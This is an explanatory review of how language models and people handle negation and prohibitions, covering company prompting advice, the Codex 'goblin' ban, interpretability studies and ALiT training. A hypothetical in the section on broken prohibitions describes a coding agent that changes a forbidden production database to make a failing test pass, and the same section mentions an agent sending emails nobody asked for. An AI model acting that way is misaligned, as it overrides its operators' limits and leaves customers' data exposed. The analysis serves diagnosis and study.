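The text encoder is also a likely source of the image generators' failures. Hwang and colleagues found that in CLIP, a widely used encoder of images and text, the vector for a phrase of the form "X not Y" had a similarity of 0.79 to the sum of the vectors for X and Y, but only 0.27 to their difference. Part of this gap may be unrelated to negation, because text vectors often share a large common component that subtraction cancels. Hwang and colleagues also argue that attention-based models can't subtract one concept from another, but this claim is too strong, because language models also use attention and can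 lower the probability of a forbidden word.

Having a language model rewrite the prompt for an image generator doesn't necessarily help. When Hwang and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for an image of love without a white bear, a language model expanded the prompt but kept the words "white bears", and the picture still contained one. The language model had preserved the exclusion, but in a form the image generator couldn't use.

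In NegVQA, the language model reads the question directly, so the "not" can't be lost in a separate text encoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a lack of training examples contributes, noting that only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA, a typical model of this kind, contain "not".

The robots' failures involve the link between language and vision. When Li and colleagues prevented the action generator from using the instruction directly, the robot's actions still differed between permitted and excluded instructions. When they instead prevented the image representation from using the instruction, the difference almost disappeared. The rewriting method in the table failed partly because the small language model sometimes dropped the exclusion, turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate".

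## Prohibitions in deployed systems

Developers who build products on language models usually put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish prompt-writing advice that recommends positive guidance over prohibitions in at least some situations, but none of them supports that recommendation with data.

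### What the companies advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "Tell Claude what to do instead of what not to do" as its first tip for controlling the format of a reply, not among its general principles. It suggests replacing "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". Markdown uses symbols to mark headings, bold type and lists. If the second instruction works better, that may be because it describes the result more fully, rather than because it avoids a negation.

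OpenAI gives similar advice in a help article: "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead". The article's weaker example tells a customer-service agent, in capital letters, not to ask for a username or password and not to repeat itself. The better example still rules out questions about personal information, but also tells the agent to diagnose the problem and refer the customer to a help page.

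Google's *Prompt design strategies* tells developers that they can say "what to do and not to do", but claims that an example to follow works better than an example to avoid. It illustrates this by pairing "Don't end haikus with a question" with a haiku that breaks the rule, and "Always end haikus with an assertion" with one meant to follow it. The instruction and the example change together, so the illustration can't separate their effects. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* compares examples of a good style with instructions about what to avoid, which also mixes two differences: examples versus instructions, and what to do versus what to avoid.

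Controlled tests support the advice for some demands and wordings but not as a general rule, as Zhan and colleagues found. The companies' other recommendations suggest that several problems with prohibitions have little to do with the word "not":

- **Position.** In its guide to Gemini 3, Google warns that the model may drop negative constraints that come too early in a complex prompt, and recommends putting them at the end. The same warning covers word counts and formatting rules.
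- **Breadth.** Google also warns that "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic. The suggested replacement asks for calculations based on the supplied text and prohibits only outside information.
- **Exceptions.** In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, the advice is to keep "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions. For matters of judgement, OpenAI prefers instructions that explain how to decide.
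- **Reasons.** Anthropic improves "NEVER use ellipses" by explaining that software will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. The improved version still says "never".

When developers turn off Claude Opus 5's written reasoning, the model sometimes prints the tags that normally enclose it. Anthropic recommends telling the model not to print internal tags, and reports that naming the thinking tags in the ban works less well. It also advises developers to remove any rule against thinking, because such rules make the tags appear more often. This fits the idea that naming a forbidden item makes it more likely to appear, but Anthropic publishes no rates, and its recommended instruction also changes what the model may say before it uses a tool.

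### Prohibitions the companies write themselves

The companies' own prompts contain many prohibitions. Just after its tip about saying what to do, Anthropic offers a longer prompt for reducing formatting that includes "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". To address unrequested actions, such as drafting an email nobody asked for, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends defining what the model "should and should not do". Google provides a prompt template with an optional space for "Dos and don'ts".

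OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* recommends an affirmative instruction to reduce formatting and a prohibition to reduce stock phrases. The first asks for clear, concise paragraphs, and the second tells the model to avoid "delve", "leverage" and a list of other expressions. This makes sense because "write in paragraphs" describes the wanted result, but no short affirmative instruction excludes "delve" while allowing every other word.

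Thariq Shihipar describes a change in the opposite direction in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). The system prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to forbid multi-line comment blocks. It now instructs the model to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom". Shihipar explains that the old rule prevented bad comments by earlier models but was wrong for some users and some complex code.

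Anthropic also removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with "no measurable loss" on coding evaluations. That result doesn't show that affirmative wording works better, because the cut removed many kinds of instruction at once and the new rule about comments requires something different from the old one. In a heavily commented file, for example, the new rule may call for a long comment that the old rule forbids.

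Some evidence suggests that standing instructions help in deployed products. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic compared the model with and without the system prompt, so the result can't show whether prohibitions work better or worse than affirmative rules.

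For agents that handle payments, Anthropic recommends a prompt that tells the model never to send money itself, but warns that the prompt doesn't enforce this rule. If an agent must never pay, the company advises developers to give it a tool for requesting payments and no tool that can move money. Like blocking tokens, this restriction works even if the model ignores the instruction.

### The goblins in Codex

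A prohibition in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and the habit behind it are unusually well documented. OpenAI posted what appears to be the agent's full system prompt on GitHub. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the prompt forbids GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that training had taught the company's models to use creatures such as goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI later traced much of the increase to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

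During training, a reward signal scores a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI found that in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without them. As mentions of these words rose in training with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI also found many examples containing these words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It thinks earlier models' outputs had become training material for later ones, which reinforced the habit.

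OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5's training had started before the company found the cause, so it added the prohibition to Codex as a stopgap. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Gizmodo's list of forbidden creatures doesn't include frogs.

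It isn't clear how well the prohibition worked, because OpenAI published no figures for its effect. Across OpenAI's products, mentions of goblins and gremlins were more common with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4, but the published trend doesn't separate Codex from other uses. OpenAI lets users start Codex without the prohibition, so a researcher could compare the same tasks with and without it.

OpenAI added the prohibition on goblins to Codex's prompt because the model was already talking about them. Someone who didn't know this might see a goblin in Codex's output and wrongly conclude that the prohibition had caused it. The same problem affects other observations of deployed systems. Developers tend to prohibit what their models already do too often, so prohibited behaviour may be common even if every prohibition reduces it.

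Incident counts also don't measure how often models violate prohibitions. A hundred reported breaches would be a breach rate of 10% if they came from 1,000 sessions, but 0.001% if they came from 10 million. Users are more likely to report a deleted file than a missing summary, so reports can also make prohibitions look less reliable than affirmative instructions even if models follow both equally well.

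### Four causes of a broken prohibition

Suppose an operator tells a coding agent not to change the production database, which holds customers' data, but the agent changes it while trying to make a failing test pass. The outcome alone doesn't show why the agent failed to follow the instruction.

The model may have misread the negation and taken the change as permitted or even requested. Tests by Zhan and colleagues suggest that this is less likely when a strong model is given a short, plain ban than when the rule is convoluted and names the permitted action only as an exception.

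A model may also break a prohibition because the instruction is no longer in its context window, the text it can take in at once. Because this window is limited, systems that run for a long time often replace older messages with a summary. If the summary omits the ban, the model can't follow it. OpenAI advises developers to preserve completed actions, active assumptions, unresolved blockers and the next goal, among other things. Its list has no separate item for prohibitions, so a ban that a user mentioned in passing might be kept only if it counts as an active assumption. An instruction can also remain in the context but have less effect. Shihipar reports that earlier Claude models were sometimes more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context than near the start.

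A trained habit can override a ban that the model understands and still has in its context. The goblin case shows how such a habit can form, although OpenAI's account doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 broke the ban. Anthropic reports a clearer case in its tests of Claude Fable 5.2, which still thought first when told to answer directly without deliberating, except at low effort settings. Part of that instruction is affirmative, so a failure to process negation is not the obvious explanation.

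Finally, the agent may interpret the ban correctly but give passing the test higher priority and change the database anyway. The failure is then in how it prioritizes the rule, not in how it processes negation. The positive instruction "Leave the production database exactly as it is" would create the same conflict, and the agent could break that too. An operator who mistakes this for a language problem may keep rewording the ban when the agent should not have had access to the database at all.

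Some apparent breaches have simpler explanations. Shihipar found requests in which Claude Code received both "DO NOT add comments" and "leave documentation as appropriate" from different sources. If the code needs a comment, the model can't follow both instructions. An agent may also take an unwanted action that nobody prohibited. The unrequested emails that Anthropic describes go beyond the task, but they break a prohibition only if someone had told the agent not to send them.

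### Telling the causes apart

An investigator needs the exact text the model received just before the breach, because that text may no longer include the operator's full prompt. The investigator can then rerun the task, changing one thing at a time.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it | Change that should reduce breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Misread negation | The model restates the ban as permission, or breaks it even when the task gives it no reason to | A matched affirmative wording |
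| Lost instruction | The ban is missing from the model's input, or breaches increase as the ban gets further away | Restoring the ban or repeating it near the end |
| Trained habit | The behaviour is common without any instruction and continues under a matched affirmative wording | Further training |
| Task put before the rule | The model describes the ban correctly and breaks it mainly when it blocks the task | An allowed way to finish the task, or no access to the forbidden action |

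An agent can still break a reworded ban out of habit or to complete its task, so the investigator also needs to vary the task. If the agent changes the database even when every test already passes, habit becomes more likely. If it does so only when the ban keeps it from passing a test, the conflict between the ban and the task is a better explanation. The causes can also combine, for example when a habit returns after a summary omits the ban.

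The model's written reasoning can help, but it isn't conclusive. If the agent writes, before making a change, that the operator has forbidden it, the agent is unlikely to have simply misread the instruction. If the reasoning doesn't mention the prohibition, that is weaker evidence, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its output. The agent's later explanation is weaker still, because a model that can restate a rule, as Kruthof's could, may not have taken it into account when it acted.

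Repeating a task once or twice is rarely enough to measure how reliably an agent obeys a ban. If an agent breaks the ban in 10% of runs, ten independent runs will contain no breach about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To have an 80% chance of detecting that a revised prompt cuts the rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 435 runs with each prompt.

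## How people and models compute "not X"

People and models can break the same ban for different reasons, so their behaviour alone doesn't show how they get from "X" to "not X". Psychologists have studied this in people by timing responses and recording brain activity. Researchers can go further with language models because they can read and change any internal value while a model runs.

### Whether readers think of X first

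Electrodes on the scalp detect a small negative voltage, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word. It is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before. Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, showed people sentences in parts, such as "A sparrow / is not / a vehicle", and asked whether each was true. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* illustrates their results with sentences about bees:

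| Sentence | Truth | N400 |
|---|---|---|
| A bee is an insect | True | Smaller |
| A bee is a truck | False | Larger |
| A bee is not an insect | False | Smaller |
| A bee is not a truck | True | Larger |

The N400 depended on whether the two nouns were related, and adding "not" made no difference to that pattern.

The psychologist Barbara Kaup and others explain such findings with a two-step account, in which a reader first imagines the situation without the negation, such as a bee that is a truck, and then rejects or revises it. *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* notes that written negation has often affected brain activity only after 600 milliseconds or more, which fits a late second step.

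Kaup and colleagues also found evidence for the account in a task that didn't ask about truth. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes how people read a sentence such as "The star is not above the plus", saw a picture, and said whether both objects in it had appeared in the sentence. They answered faster when the picture showed the star above the plus, contrary to the sentence, as would be expected if they had already imagined the star there.

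Fischler and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. "Truck" is unrelated to "bee" and hard to predict after "A bee is not a", because thousands of other nouns would also make the sentence true. The word could therefore produce a large N400 even in a reader who understood "not" immediately.

### Where the two-step account fails

The two-step account fails as a general rule, because people can use a negation immediately when the sentence gives them a reason to expect it. *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) argued that earlier studies often confused whether a statement was true with whether anyone would naturally say it. For example, "A bee is not a truck" is true, but it doesn't answer any question a listener is likely to have.

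One of Nieuwland and Kuperberg's example sentences is "Traveling in Baghdad isn't very safe because of the war". Replacing "safe" with "dangerous" makes it false. In natural negated sentences like this one, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, much as they do in affirmative sentences. Readers must therefore have taken "isn't" into account by the time they reached the adjective. The N400 difference disappeared in negated sentences that sounded unnatural.

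But a useful negation doesn't always remove the delay. In *Informative Use of Negation*, people guessed the meanings of invented words, so learning that a guess was wrong gave them information, but "not" still had no effect on the N400.

A ready opposite may also let people skip the second step. Mayo, Schul and Burnstein argued in 2004 that how well people negate something may depend on how they encode it, and contrasted "I am not guilty" with "I am innocent". A listener can store "not guilty" as "innocent" and forget about guilt. "Not Spanish" has no such opposite, so the listener has to remember both "Spanish" and that it doesn't apply.

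### "Not good" is not quite "bad"

People don't simply replace a negated word with its opposite, even when one exists. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés et al., 2024) tested whether "not good" means the same as "good", something weaker than "good", the same as "bad", or something else, such as "unacceptable".

In an online experiment, 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" one word at a time and moved a cursor to rate them on a scale, for example from "bad" to "good". For affirmative phrases, they moved the cursor towards the adjective's end of the scale from 300 milliseconds after the adjective appeared. For negated phrases, they first moved it towards the adjective's end, between 450 and 580 milliseconds, and towards the opposite end only from 700 milliseconds. They stopped closer to the middle than they did for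 the opposite adjective, so they rated "not good" as less negative than "bad".

People in this experiment received feedback on their ratings, which could have taught them how to rate "not good". Zuanazzi and colleagues repeated the experiment without feedback on 55 new people and found the same pattern for every negated phrase except those with "not not". The early drift supports the idea that people briefly read "not good" as "good". But the phrases had no context, and Nieuwland and Kuperberg's results suggest that context can remove the delay.

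Zuanazzi and colleagues also measured the magnetic fields produced by people's brains and trained a program on the recordings for affirmative phrases to tell opposite adjectives apart. The program still distinguished negated adjectives better than chance within 600 milliseconds, though less accurately than affirmative ones. If "not bad" had produced the pattern for "good", the program would have classified it as "good". They conclude that negation weakens the representation of an adjective without inverting it. Because one type of rhythmic activity increased in areas that control movement, they also propose that the brain suppresses the negated meaning, though they call this mechanism "putative".

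People who rate "not good" between "good" and "bad" may have fully processed the negation, since many things that aren't good are mediocre. The results may not apply to "not an amphibian", because a noun such as "amphibian" has no such scale.

### Three ways to look inside a model

Because each layer adds to the list of numbers at a position, the final list in a model with L layers is a sum:

h = E + Σ(Aᵢ + Fᵢ), for i from 1 to L,

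where E represents the token at that position, Aᵢ is the output of the attention heads in layer i and Fᵢ is the output of the feed-forward block. The model then converts h into logits.

The logit lens applies that last conversion early, to an unfinished sum or to a single output such as A₁₄. If converting A₁₄ gives "solid" a high score and "gas" a low one, A₁₄ directly pushes the answer towards "solid". The lens shows only this direct effect, and later layers can also use A₁₄ in other ways.

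Activation patching tests whether a component affects the model's answer. A researcher runs the model on "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and on the same sentence with "not", then copies one component's output from the affirmative run into the negated run. If the answer flips from "dog" to "frog", that component helped produce the negated answer.

Ablation switches a component off. One way to do this is to replace the component's output with zeros, but that can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so any errors may reflect general damage. To avoid this, *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) restricts each attention head to the current token and the first token, which only marks the beginning of the text. The head then cannot bring in information from the rest of the prompt. At the end of a prompt, the six models studied already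 gave these two tokens 64% to 80% of their attention, so the change should be fairly mild.

### A correct signal that later layers override

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of affirmative and negated questions, used GPT-4 to expand them to 162, and put each pair into four sentence templates. Each of the resulting 648 items has one correct answer for the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and another for the negated prompt, such as "dog". They tested base models with roughly 7 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

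A model is accurate on a negated prompt if it gives "dog" a higher logit than "frog". Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, which only requires "not" to move the logits in the right direction:

ℓ₋(dog) − ℓ₋(frog) > ℓ₊(dog) − ℓ₊(frog).

Here ℓ₋ is the logit under the negated prompt and ℓ₊ the logit under the affirmative one. If "frog" leads by 6 under the affirmative prompt and by 1 under the negated prompt, the model is sensitive to the negation but still gives the wrong answer.

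| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Sensitivity | Negated accuracy with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models weren't guessing, even though their accuracy on negated prompts was near 50%. A Llama model that ignored "not" would have picked the affirmative answer as often as it did without the "not", and scored 4.8% on the negated prompts. High sensitivity shows that the negation almost always had some effect. It doesn't show that the models had worked out the right answer, because even a tiny shift counts.

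Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention heads in the middle and later layers, which they call shortcut heads. These heads promote words associated with the excluded category, such as "frog" for "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not". When the researchers switched off all attention at the final position from a certain layer upwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points. In Llama, the best starting layer was 17 of 32. Accuracy on affirmative prompts was already close to normal by the best starting layer, so the models seem to have little need for the later heads on these questions.

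The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer for each model on the same items they used to measure the improvement. All six models still failed on about a third of the negated prompts, so shortcut heads explain only part of the problem.

The shortcut seems to form early in training. In saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated inputs dropped sharply in the first stages, then recovered and levelled off. The model apparently learned which words go together before it learned that "not" can override those associations.

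### Suppression or construction

Zhou and colleagues compare two hypotheses about how models answer negated questions correctly. Under the suppression hypothesis, a model asked for an animal that is not an amphibian raises the probability of animals in general and then lowers that of frogs, toads and newts. Under the construction hypothesis, it combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that raises the probability of answers such as "dog". Adding the separate effects of the two words wouldn't produce "dog", because "not" doesn't make any particular animal more likely and "amphibian" makes "frog" more likely.

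They examined Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in detail and found the following sequence:

1. Attention carries information about "not" to the excluded phrase. By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell from the model's activity at that phrase whether the prompt was negated.
2. Attention in the middle layers carries the combined information to the end of the prompt. Switching it off around layer 14 in Llama caused a sharp drop in negated accuracy.
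3. The output of these middle layers promotes words that fit the negated phrase. The logit lens showed "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".
4. Later feed-forward blocks promote specific answers. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one component promoted "Windows".

To measure how common this was, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check the ten most promoted words at each of nine middle layers. It found at least one word related to "not Y", where Y is the excluded category, in more than 80% of examples. Among the most suppressed words, it found at least one related to Y in more than 30% of examples. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both suppression and construction, and that construction is more prominent.

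There is good evidence that both occur, but the two percentages don't measure how much each contributes. An example counts if one of 90 words matches, and many more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia". A baseline, such as how often the words promoted for affirmative prompts happen to fit the negated phrase, would show how many of these matches are due to chance. The evidence for the last step is also weaker. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 examples by hand and found components that clearly promoted a suitable answer in eight of them.

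Their method can also miss some suppression. They applied the logit lens only to the negated prompts, so they could detect a head that pushed "frog" down, but not one that pushed "frog" up under the affirmative prompt and stopped doing so under the negated one. Detecting that kind of change requires comparing the two runs.

### A weaker memory and a favourite replacement

Yoon and colleagues made that comparison in four instruction-tuned models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, using cases where the negation had produced a suitable new answer.

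In Gemma, information about "not" also travelled indirectly. It first affected the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", then reached the end of the prompt in the middle layers. There, the negation shifted the model's activity in a similar direction regardless of the question. The shift for a typical question had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the average shift.

To test whether this shared direction affected the models' answers, Yoon and colleagues subtracted it from the activity at the end of the negated prompts. The share of cases in which Gemma 3 12B gave its original answer rose from 4.6% to 41.8%. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5 9B, where the share rose from 1.1% to 11.6%, and absent in Llama 3.1 8B at the layer they chose for this test. Subtracting the direction at other layers had larger effects in both models, but a single shared direction seems to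 explain less of their behaviour than of Gemma's.

Yoon and colleagues then found three changes in later layers of Gemma:

- **Weaker retrieval.** Some attention heads normally look at "Spain" and help to produce "Madrid". Under negation, they pay less attention to "Spain".
- **A preserved category.** Other heads look more at "the capital of" and support cities in general.
- **A favourite replacement.** Certain neurons, which are single units in the feed-forward blocks, promote particular cities. They tend to promote the same ones whichever city the question excludes.

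To test these parts, they restored the activity from the original question and measured how far the model's preference moved back towards its original answer. Restoring five heads reversed 21.4% of the change, compared with 2.1% for five random heads. Restoring 256 neurons reversed 24.7%, compared with 0.1% for 256 random neurons. Restoring both selected sets together reversed 35.2%, which leaves almost two-thirds of the change unexplained.

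The neurons' roles are also less distinct than the list suggests. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the change in the neurons that supposedly promote a replacement, the original answer's probability fell by a factor of about 3,900 (geometric mean), and the replacement's probability fell by a factor of about 3. At that strength, the neurons favoured the replacement mainly by suppressing the original answer.

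### Why confident answers survive

If negation lowers an answer's logit by a limited amount, an answer with a large enough lead will survive. The failures partly fit this explanation, since they showed a weaker version of the correction seen in the successes. In one of Gemma's retrieval heads, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated it.

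Strengthening the correction reversed some failures. Yoon and colleagues tested 606 cases in which Gemma repeated its answer. Removing the part of five attention heads' output that came from words such as "Spain" reduced repetition from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%.

It is unclear why confidence helps an answer survive. Stronger support from the retrieval heads doesn't seem to explain it. If it did, that support should have been larger in the failures, but Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in any of the four models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was smaller. An answer's lead may come from parts of the model that these tests didn't cover.

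### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It exaggerates the effect that "not" already has on the model and trains the model to reproduce the exaggerated version. For each pair of questions, it works as follows:

1. A frozen copy of the model computes the logits for the first token of the answer to the original question, z₊, and to the negated question, z₋.
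2. The method extends the difference between them: z(β) = z₊ + β(z₋ − z₊). At β = 1, the result is the model's normal response to the negated question.
3. It picks the smallest β of at least 1 that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by a margin of αm. Here, m is the original answer's lead over the runner-up and α is a fixed setting.
4. It trains the model to match the probabilities given by z(β), with a penalty for changing its answers to questions without a negation.

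Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes them to 7 and 6.5, so "Madrid" still has the higher logit. At a given β, "Paris" leads by 3.5β − 4. With α = 0.5, the required margin is 2, so β must be about 1.7. The training target then gives "Paris" about 6.9 and "Madrid" about 4.9. If "Madrid" had originally led by only 2, the same change would already have put "Paris" far enough ahead, and the method would have left the target at β = 1.

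Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on negated questions from PopQA and compared the result with three other methods. Fine-tuning teaches the model a specific replacement answer. Unlikelihood training only lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimisation teaches the model to prefer a replacement over the original.

| Method | Answer changed, PopQA | Answer changed, other tests | Right category, other tests | Variety of answers, other tests |
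|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood training | 99.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

Variety is the share of answers in each category that differ from the most common one. Only ALiT scored well on all four measures, and the gain carried over to five tests it hadn't trained on, including questions about images.

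ALiT didn't remove the problem of favourite answers. The trained model changed only 40.2% of answers that were its usual reply to such questions, compared with 67.1% of other answers. Both figures are far below the overall rates in the table, so Yoon and colleagues must have selected or weighted the cases differently for this breakdown. The two sets of figures therefore can't be compared directly.

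The results also don't show that ALiT makes models better at obeying bans. ALiT trains a model to change its answer when a question is negated, which is a matter of comprehension. On IFEval, a general test of following instructions, the score barely changed, from 80.2% to 80.4%.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. agree on much of the mechanism. Both found that "not" first affects other words in the prompt, and that its effect reaches the end of the prompt in the middle layers. Both also found that models make the excluded answer less likely as well as making others more likely, and that a model can respond to the negation and still give the wrong answer.

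Two studies disagree about where the replacement comes from. Zhou and colleagues argue that the model builds it from the excluded category, so that "not gas" leads to "solid". Yoon and colleagues found that the model promotes much the same words whatever it has to exclude. Part of Zhou and colleagues' evidence fits both accounts, because a model that promoted "America" for every question about places would also seem to have constructed "not in Asia". Showing that the model promotes other places for "not in America" would help to rule out this possibility.

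The different tasks may also explain the disagreement. Zhou and colleagues mostly excluded categories, some of which leave few alternatives, since whatever isn't a gas is usually a solid or a liquid. Yoon and colleagues often excluded a single answer, such as Madrid, and the remaining cities share nothing that distinguishes them from Madrid. A model may construct "not X" when there is a ready alternative and otherwise give an answer it already tends to produce. Neither study tested this explanation, though it would parallel the distinction that Mayo, Schul and Burnstein drew for people.

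The two groups also used different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Zhou and colleagues studied the base model, while Yoon and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned one. Instruction tuning could have changed how the model handles negation.

The two explanations of failure are easier to reconcile. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to heads that promote the wrong answer, and Yoon and colleagues to a correction that is too weak. A head that keeps attending to "Spain" and promoting "Madrid" fits both descriptions. Zhou and colleagues' treatment may have worked better because it switched off all attention in many layers, whereas Yoon and colleagues removed only part of the output of five heads. Applying both treatments to the same models and questions would show how much the explanations overlap.

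### Whether people do it differently

Yoon and colleagues claim there is a basic difference between people, who retrieve the original meaning and use it to work out what to exclude, and models, which only suppress the original answer and promote a preferred alternative.

The human evidence doesn't support such a sharp contrast. Yoon et al. cite Fischler et al., Mayo et al., and Nieuwland and Kuperberg for their description of how people process negation. Fischler et al.'s results are consistent with readers considering the affirmative meaning first, but they don't show that readers then use it to choose an alternative. Nieuwland and Kuperberg found that people can take a negation into account without a separate second step. Yoon et al. are more cautious in an appendix than in their main text, acknowledging that the human processes may not be strictly sequential.

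Zuanazzi and colleagues found a weakened representation of the negated adjective and proposed suppression as the mechanism, which suggests a similarity between people and models. Zhou and colleagues cite the same work as support for construction, although it found that "not good" doesn't become "bad". Measurements of whole-brain activity are much coarser than measurements of single attention heads, so a resemblance between the two doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

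The most likely difference between people and models is whether they still give their usual answer when the question rules it out. People asked to name a city that isn't the capital of Spain might also say "Paris" more often than any other city. But if asked for a city that isn't the capital of France, they would probably name a different one, whereas Gemma often still answers "Paris". This remains a guess because Yoon and colleagues didn't test people.

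## Whether naming a forbidden thing makes it more likely

The idea that a ban can backfire comes from psychology. In 1987, Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud for five minutes and ring a bell whenever they thought of a white bear. People told not to think of one still rang the bell repeatedly. When these people were then told to think of a white bear, they did so more often than people told to do so from the start.

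Wegner later explained this rebound with his theory of ironic processes. Someone suppressing a thought deliberately looks for other things to think about, while a less effortful process checks whether the forbidden thought has come back. This check can bring the thought to mind. If a demanding task takes up attention, the deliberate search weakens but the check continues.

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a 2020 meta-analysis by Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, found that while people were suppressing a thought, it became more frequent only if they also had another task to do. After they stopped suppressing it, the thought rebounded with or without the other task.

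Experiments on language models differ from Wegner's because the ban is still in the prompt when researchers measure its effect. The closest human comparison is the increase in unwanted thoughts while people are still trying to suppress them, which depends on giving them a second task. Some researchers imitate that task by adding distracting text, but a model still applies all its layers to each new token, so the extra text doesn't take up its processing capacity the way mental arithmetic takes up a person's attention.

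### Active or more likely

After a ban, the forbidden item may remain active inside a model, meaning that researchers can detect it in the model's internal activity. The ban may also cause rebound, where the model becomes more likely to produce the item than it would be without the ban. An item can be active without being likely to appear, for example if the model uses its representation of the item to avoid it.

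A ban also does two things at once, because it names the item and forbids it. Separating these effects takes at least three prompts:

| Prompt | Names sheep | Forbids sheep |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe a farm." | No | No |
| "Sheep are mammals. Describe a farm." | Yes | No |
| "Describe a farm. Do not mention sheep." | Yes | Yes |

If L is the log-odds of the word "sheep" under each prompt, then

L(ban) − L(no mention) = [L(mention) − L(no mention)] + [L(ban) − L(mention)].

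The left side is the total effect of adding the ban. On the right, the first bracket is the effect of naming sheep, and the second is the effect of forbidding them. Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1% when the prompt doesn't mention it, 10% when the prompt merely mentions it and 4% when the prompt forbids it. The ban has caused a rebound from 1% to 4%, even though the words "do not" cut the probability from 10% to 4%.

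Someone deciding whether to add a ban to a prompt needs to know its total effect. Testing whether models mishandle the negation requires comparing the ban with a mention of the same thing that doesn't forbid it.

### Rebound measured without a mention

Logan Mann and colleagues tested nine open models in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, using about 5,000 prompts built from templates. Each prompt set a topic, forbade a word and then added as many as 1,024 tokens of distracting text, which was either related to the topic, grammatical filler or repetition. One prompt, for example, asked for writing about farm animals, forbade "sheep" and continued with a sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers then measured the probability that the forbidden word would come next.

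They report rebound in almost every model, with the strongest effect after text related to the topic. Their main measure is

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(word after text of length ℓ) − average log₂ p(word after the longest texts).

For Llama 3 8B Instruct with related text, the forbidden word was about 9,400 times as likely at the peak as after the longest texts. This is a difference of 13.2 bits, where each bit is a doubling.

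Both terms in this formula come from prompts that contain the ban. The measure shows that the forbidden word becomes less likely as the instruction gets further away, but a model that ignored "do not" and tended to repeat recent words would show the same pattern. The distracting text can also change which words fit grammatically at the end of the prompt.

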